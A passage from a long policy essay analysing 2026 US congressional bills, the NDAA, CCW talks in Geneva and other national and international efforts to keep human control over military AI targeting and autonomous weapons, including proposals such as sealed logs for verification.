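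Even a well-kept repository would miss some of the worst errors. A person caught the mistakes involving the rejected lorries, but a wrong strike enters the record only if someone finds out that it was wrong. The strike on the school at Minab might not have counted as a system failure, since the software displayed the label that people had given the school. Just Security similarly criticizes the individual bills because few of them require the Pentagon to record civilian harm or cases where people relied too much on the software.

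In its draft of the FY 2027 NDAA, the Senate Armed Services Committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the draft also authorises a separate command for autonomous systems and orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. Greater use of AI is compatible with more checks, but the checks depend on people with the time to carry them out. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office, which is separate from the offices that develop weapons, responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

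### Surveillance of people in the United States

The Pentagon includes the National Security Agency, so limits on the Pentagon's domestic use of AI also affect intelligence work. For instance, an intelligence agency could buy phone-location records from a data broker and have a model list everyone who attended three particular protests, with their homes, workplaces and friends. A team of analysts could have done this before, but it would have taken months, and someone might have questioned the purpose.

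The Coons–Reed bill would forbid the defence secretary to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant. It would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover the broker's records. But the same sentence exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying the records is legal, as agencies have generally maintained, the exemption could permit the whole operation. The ban would then be little stricter than the "any lawful use" standard, which Anthropic refused to accept.

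Gillibrand's bill is more specific. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as the use of data over time to infer someone's habits, movements or associations, and a "persistent person-centric analytic product" as a dossier, watchlist, score or similar record about an identifiable person. The list of protesters would fit both definitions, so an agency could not argue that it was only searching a database. The bill's exceptions for cybersecurity and force protection could still be interpreted too broadly. For example, a base commander could describe protesters outside the gate as a force-protection issue.

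The committee followed Coons and Reed on this clause of the draft, and the Arms Control Association finds the clause's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. If negotiators could improve only one clause, this would be a good choice, because testing cannot determine whether the Pentagon should compile a list of protesters.

### Waivers, exemptions and lost speed

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defence secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances". The secretary would first have to show that the weapon makes no more errors than trained people in a similar role. This condition is sensible but demanding. If people wrongly attack 5 per cent of the time and the weapon does so 7 per cent of the time, testers would need roughly 2,200 cases for each to have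 a good chance of detecting the difference. The Pentagon would also have to measure how often people are wrong, which it should do even without the bill.

The Senate committee adopted her ban without the waiver, so its text is stricter. The difference may be small in practice, because the ban covers only force used without "appropriate" judgment, and a department that decides for itself what is appropriate will seldom need a waiver.

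The Coons–Reed bill tries to clarify that word by sorting weapons into two levels of human judgment. Level 1 means little or no risk to life if the weapon fails, and level 2 means moderate to high risk. But the levels describe only risk, and the bill's operative provisions don't state how much human judgment either one requires. An official could correctly classify the circling munition as level 2 and still not know whether anyone has to look at the launcher.

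The bill's exemptions are also wider than the directive's. It would exempt supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on anything, not just on bases or crewed ships and vehicles, provided the weapons fire at objects. Exempt weapons would not have to meet the bill's testing requirements or go through its review, though the directive's own testing rules would still apply for as long as the Pentagon kept them. The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" but exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts the program that ranked the truck. If Just Security is right that the committee's version applies to AI used in targeting, that version is better on this point.

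One exemption is for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The secretary could grant it after finding the weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. (Just Security describes the exempt weapons as the supervised ones, contrary to the bill's text.) Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) is probably referring to this exemption when it reports that the bill would require human oversight and a manual override only until systems reach "a reliability threshold".

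It is reasonable to relax supervision when a machine does better without it, but the committee objection is legally doubtful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overrule an executive decision without passing a bill and presenting it to the president. An administration could therefore treat a committee's objection as advice. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids this problem because it goes through both chambers and to the president, but that process is so slow that Congress might never approve a weapon that deserved approval.

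The need for speed is also the main objection to the whole effort. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Coons's office, accepts much of this objection. The sponsors write that Chinese and Russian investment demands speed and that failing to match it risks losing a decisive military advantage. But they argue that "speed must be matched with care" because lethal autonomous systems are new territory.

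The bill also makes concessions to speed. A verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system. An agency could therefore replace a language model each month without a new review, as long as someone considers the new model substantially similar. That makes the bill workable, but two versions of a model can behave quite differently, so much depends on who makes that judgment. The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review for a system going into a real conflict. The bill allows such a waiver to run "for longer than one year" and sets no upper limit, which may be a drafting error for "no longer than".

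A rough estimate suggests that reviews alone would not slow the Pentagon much. Of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February, suppose 90 needed a review every three years. An under secretary with a competent staff could manage the resulting 30 reviews a year, or about one every eight working days. Testing is more likely to cause delays. If the test office can now handle 30 systems a year and loses two thirds of its capacity along with its funding, it could handle ten, and the backlog would grow by 20 a year. Only the 378 and the two thirds are real figures. If Congress passed the law and accepted the cut, opponents of oversight could criticize the resulting backlog.

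### Secrecy

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes two kinds of opacity that make each other worse. Even experts often can't explain why a model produced a given answer. In national security, the model is also part of a classified system, so most people who might question the answer never see it.

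With an ordinary secret programme, a congressional committee can at least ask the officials in charge why they acted. If an officer struck a building because software ranked it highly as a target, an honest answer may explain very little. The committee then needs test results, records and someone on its staff who can interpret them. Under Gillibrand's bill, the Pentagon would write the summary of testing that goes to Congress. Members who find the summary inadequate can demand more, but they may not be able to tell the public about their concerns.

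Deeks suggests treating the riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert action. American law requires the president to approve a covert operation in writing and to notify the intelligence committees. A similar statute for AI would make a senior official take personal responsibility and would inform Congress without making the information public. Gillibrand's bill resembles this, with an under secretary or the vice chairman in place of the president. Like the covert-action rules, the bill is weakened by letting the executive branch delay notice in circumstances it judges to be extraordinary.

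She also looks to people inside the government, such as agency lawyers and inspectors general, who have clearances and can ask questions early. They need enough technical knowledge to notice, for example, that a test set contained no lorries. Outside the government, she sees technology companies and foreign allies as possible checks because they know things that the public doesn't. The Anthropic case shows how much a company can lose by taking on that role. An ally can refuse to share intelligence with a system it distrusts, though a smaller country that depends on American protection will be slow to refuse.

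Some scrutiny can be public. GAO's October audit exposed gaps in monitoring without revealing anything an enemy could use. Congress could likewise require yearly public totals from the incident repository of wrong identifications, overrides and civilian casualties, without places or system names. Delaying publication by a year or two would address most of the concern the Pentagon might raise that even totals reveal weaknesses, since the department expects to replace its models much sooner.

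### The defence bill in early December

The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill has less on AI than the Senate draft. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which overlaps with the Senate's repository and so has a fair chance of staying in the final bill. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force.

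That wording clearly covers the program that ranked the truck. But the House would leave the Pentagon to write the rules, and the department has already missed one deadline for updating the directive. The Senate draft has firmer requirements, and negotiators would do well to combine them with the House's scope.

The full Senate never voted on its draft. On 14 July a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not AI. Staff from the two chambers began merging the drafts informally in September. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026), a November analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the main disputes, which include spending, Iran, repair rights, company share buybacks and the department's name. The AI rules aren't on the list. That may mean that they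 are uncontroversial, or that the negotiators would readily trade them away.

No compromise text of the NDAA appears to have become public by 4 December. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step on a government funding bill that may also carry the NDAA. He said that the defence bill "has come together" and that the text would have to come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Government funding expires on 11 December.

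The AI provisions therefore depend partly on a separate dispute over Iran, where Democrats want to block money for offensive operations. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought the parties were "90% there" on the spending bill but were waiting for the White House, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026). President Trump could also veto the result. He vetoed the NDAA for fiscal 2021, but Congress overrode the veto.

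Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Any 2026 bill that hasn't passed by then will expire, and its sponsor will have to introduce it again. Reed, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, would normally become its chairman, and Coons would normally take over the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. They could call officials to testify about the missing directive, demand classified test results and restore the test office's money. Some incoming Democrats also want a new committee on AI. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed one for the Senate and Senator Chris Van Hollen one for both chambers, but some future committee heads worried that such a committee would complicate work already under way.

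A new majority will find it easier to investigate than to legislate, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto them. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued for putting strong limits into this year's NDAA. Accepting the current text now and tightening the surveillance clause next year looks safer than waiting for a version that is stricter, especially on surveillance, as Democrats may be tempted to do. Senate Republicans have already accepted most of the text in committee, and they might not accept it again from a Democratic chairman.

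## Rules between states

Any law Congress passes will bind only American forces. An American commander who has to look at each launcher before her munition attacks it may face an enemy whose munitions need no such check. An international agreement could remove that disadvantage, but only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping it.

### The talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group had to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument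 would be a treaty. The group's chair told diplomats that it had held 30 days of formal meetings in those three years, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Most supporters of new rules want an agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed one in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit, and any that target people. Armed forces could use the others only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

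The words "by nature" matter because other targets can become civilian again. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A commander may lawfully attack the bus while the soldiers are aboard, but if the weapon arrives an hour later, there may be only civilians on it.

Under these rules, the munition circling over the valley could be legal, since a missile launcher is always military, but one that hunted for men with rifles would be banned. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would reliably spare the wounded and people trying to surrender. Armies that expect to fight infantry will see the ban as a large sacrifice. The group's July 2026 draft contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the limit to objectives that are military by nature.

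In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared that the group's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, which reposts a statement by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. A year later, 76 states favoured negotiating, but the draft had become weaker.

### How the wording on human control changed

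In November 2024, the draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) still prohibited the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer contained this ban. Its main sentence instead read that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law.

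The draft then listed ways states "should" ensure such control. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, the same four limits the commander set for the munition over the valley. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself.

These measures are sensible, but they are worded as things a state "should" do, so a state that ignored them would not breach a binding requirement. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft no longer treated a lack of control as grounds for prohibiting a weapon.

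"Context-appropriate" can also be read very broadly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, delegates in 2025 had to consider whether it allows a person to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If it does, a commander who sets an area and a time limit has exercised control, and the phrase is close to the American standard of "appropriate" judgment.

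At the final session, which ended early on 5 September 2026, negotiators were using the phrase "control and human judgment". In this new word order, "human" may describe only the judgment, which leaves open whether software can do the controlling. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged them to apply the word to both control and judgment. In a UN transcript of the debate, one delegate argued that human control was necessary for deciding who is legally responsible for a war crime.

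Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standards and doesn't require what its delegate called "constant direct human control", according to another UN transcript.

A requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was missing from the December draft, returned in July and was removed again in September. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group also removed references to design, development and ethics. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

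A week after the session, Russia told the other parties that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, because existing law already applies in full. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also thinks existing law is enough, and it had already rejected the word "control" in March.

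China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" by consensus. But in a 2022 working paper it called a system unacceptable only if it had all five listed features, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. A munition with an off switch would not meet that definition, so China could support a ban that would apply to almost no weapons anyone wants to build.

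The group did make some progress on definitions. Just before the report's adoption, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, not a category from which the weapon chooses. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction. Under both, the munition over the valley would be an autonomous weapon, though the chair's statement doesn't settle what happens when the tank formation scatters.

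### One objection is enough

CCW members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Of the 76 states that favoured negotiations in September, 70 were CCW members, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Human Rights Watch. Those 70 are 55 per cent of the membership, which would be enough if the CCW decided by majority vote.

Before the review conference in Geneva (16 to 20 November), Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates finished after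 four in the morning on the Saturday.

States agreed that the expert group will spend two more years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The new mandate does go further than the group's earlier one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the states that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028, and Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes.

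Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They might have enough support. The ICRC points to 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in October in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough.

The case for staying in the current talks is that an agreement without the main military powers wouldn't bind the countries most likely to field these weapons. But staying lets the least willing state decide what everyone else may agree to. A separate treaty could still influence manufacturers and allies, though countries may leave a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025, five NATO countries that border Russia announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

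### The software that ranks the targets

Even a strict treaty would probably not have covered the program that ranked the truck second. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The program identifies and ranks targets, but a person gives the order to fire.

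If software passed its choice straight to an armed drone, the two together could meet the definition, because the parts need only work as one system. They would no longer meet it if an officer had to press "approve", even after only a few seconds, provided that counts as intervention. A government could then avoid the rules by requiring human approval that never changes the outcome.

The December draft would have states reduce automation bias as much as possible, but only for weapons that can attack without approval of each target. Nothing in the draft applies to a commander who approves a ranked list, although she is at least as likely to accept a wrong answer from a machine.

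Decision support is hard to regulate by treaty. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that states can ban or restrict a physical weapon much more easily than "a judgment folded into a process". A treaty on targeting software would have to define how a program that recommends strikes differs from a map, a search tool or a spreadsheet. The article proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay with people, before they have fully integrated these systems.

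### Voluntary commitments

Several voluntary agreements already cover AI used for decision support. The broadest in content is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It explicitly includes decision support systems and software that combines intelligence data.

States that endorse the declaration promise to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They also promise to test systems throughout their life, use methods auditors can examine, and train the people who approve a system's use to recognise automation bias. For the program that ranked the truck, these commitments amount to a milder version of Senator Gillibrand's bill. The declaration doesn't require a person to approve each target, and a state that breaks its promises faces no penalty. The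 February text also had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped from the revised version.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague the same month. Support has fallen since then:

| Commitment | States that joined | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts had not invited Russia |
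| Political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | China and Russia |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| Principles agreed in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | The United States and China |

The Hague text committed its signatories to very little, which is probably why Washington and Beijing could accept it. The 20 principles from A Coruña were more specific. Reuters reported that they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The figure of 35 counts only the states that signed at the summit, so it may exaggerate the decline. Still, the United States and China, which matter most to each other's planning, did not sign in A Coruña.

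In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest of these to human control, calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover Palantir's Maven system, which NATO bought for its headquarters in 2025. But NATO has no body that could inspect how a member approves its strikes, and each member decides for itself what interaction is "appropriate".

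### A possible change in Britain

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

Officials described this as an option under discussion, and no decision seems to have been published by early December. In the spring, the ministry said publicly that it had "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

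"Involvement" is a broad word, though. An officer who sets the area and time of an attack is involved, even if software picks the target. Britain could therefore change its practice considerably without changing that sentence. Under JSP 936, the most serious uses should still go to the top of the ministry, which would at least give a minister the chance to refuse.

Britain is buying military AI faster than it is making policy for it. In January the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision support software over four years, mainly for Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and at longer range. On 24 August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, according to War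 on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If that is right, Britain would have no baseline for judging whether faster targeting made its strikes more dangerous to civilians.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could later hold the other to it.

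The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 sounds much wider, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.)

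No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference.

The Chinese accounts are more cautious. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account was similar and named no limits on military systems. Either account could equally describe a promise about military decisions or a general remark about AI safety.

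Bessent also described the agreement in two inconsistent ways. He first said that humans must be involved in "any" military decision, which would seem to rule out a ship's gun that fires on missiles by itself. He then said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human, which would allow the gun and nearly everything else. The American campaign against Iran met the second standard on the first day because a president ordered the war, however little time anyone spent on each of the thousand targets.

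Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained which operations count as major, what human involvement requires or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The understanding is still useful as a political signal and gives officials on both sides a reason to keep talking, but either government would be taking a risk if it planned as though the other had accepted a limit.

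### Why human control is hard to inspect

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could count things such as missile silos, which are large, stay in place and show up in satellite pictures. Human approval leaves no such physical evidence. A single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for approval, and a technician could change that setting after the inspectors leave.

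Inspectors could learn more from the code, but states won't show it to them. Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data, and the bigger military powers are hardly more willing to share them.

Outside observers have a few clues that can sometimes expose a lack of human control, but these clues can never confirm that a person was in control. If ten drones hit ten separate vehicles within two seconds, one operator almost certainly didn't approve each attack as it happened, though a person may have picked the vehicles beforehand. A wrecked drone without a radio receiver can't have waited for approval after launch, but a working receiver shows only that somebody could have sent an approval.

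The chair's definition helps a little here, because an inspector can test a weapon's capabilities more easily than find out how its operators used it. The definition would identify the systems that need watching, but the rules on how to use them would remain just as hard to check.

### Sealed logs and other proposals

Sealed logs come closest to letting outsiders check whether a human controlled an attack while the armed force keeps its records secret. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a version in 2013. For each attack, the armed force would record what the operator saw and did, and when. It would then compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that comes out different if anyone alters the record. The force would send the hash to an international body and keep the record secret. If a missile hit a school, investigators could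 demand the record for that strike, compute its hash again and compare the two hashes to check that the record had not been altered.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the force sent the hash. The record's timestamps could also show that the officer approved the target four seconds after it appeared on screen. But the hash can't prove that the record was true to begin with, because a script could have pressed "approve", or an officer could have pressed it without looking.

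Inspectors could also check records at random. If a share *p* of the records shows an approval that was too quick, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a sample of 50 records, the chance is 92 per cent if one approval in 20 was too quick, but only about 39 per cent if one in 100 was. A force could still leave its worst strikes out of the log. Inspectors would catch this only by starting from strikes they already know about and asking for the matching records.

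No country will open its targeting records to an enemy during a war, and few would do so afterwards. Allies might share theirs with each other, especially where one supplies the intelligence and another the aircraft. The records would be worth keeping even without a treaty, because a force could use them to investigate its own mistakes.

If two states tested their systems on the same images of launchers, lorries and decoys, under shared standards, each could show how often its software makes mistakes and how fast it stops on command. The results would apply only to the version tested, and a government could submit a more cautious version than the one it uses. The tests also would not measure how long an officer looks at the screen. Shared tests are therefore more useful for allies who want to buy or connect each other's systems than for rivals who suspect each other of cheating.

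An incident channel would let a government explain quickly that a drone had lost its link and attacked by mistake. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a good precedent, because it gave the two navies a regular way to discuss collisions and near misses. A government receiving such an explanation couldn't verify it right away, and "the software did it" is also a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Over several incidents, though, it could compare the explanations with wreckage and radar tracks. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

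Exchanges of doctrine would show what officers are supposed to do, but not what happens in practice, as the dispute over Lavender illustrates. Rivals don't yet know even each other's rules, and the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 remains unpublished. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking, and that this work should be done before such errors have terrible consequences.

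During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops in which delegates worked through realistic cases with legal questions attached, according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. American and Chinese officers could apply the Shenzhen understanding to cases in the same way and write down whether a human was sufficiently involved in each. The cases could include a ship's gun in automatic mode, a munition that searches for launchers to attack for an hour, and a list of 2,000 targets that software ranked and officers approved. Each government would learn what the other thinks it has promised, without either having to reveal code. The exercise would not prove compliance.
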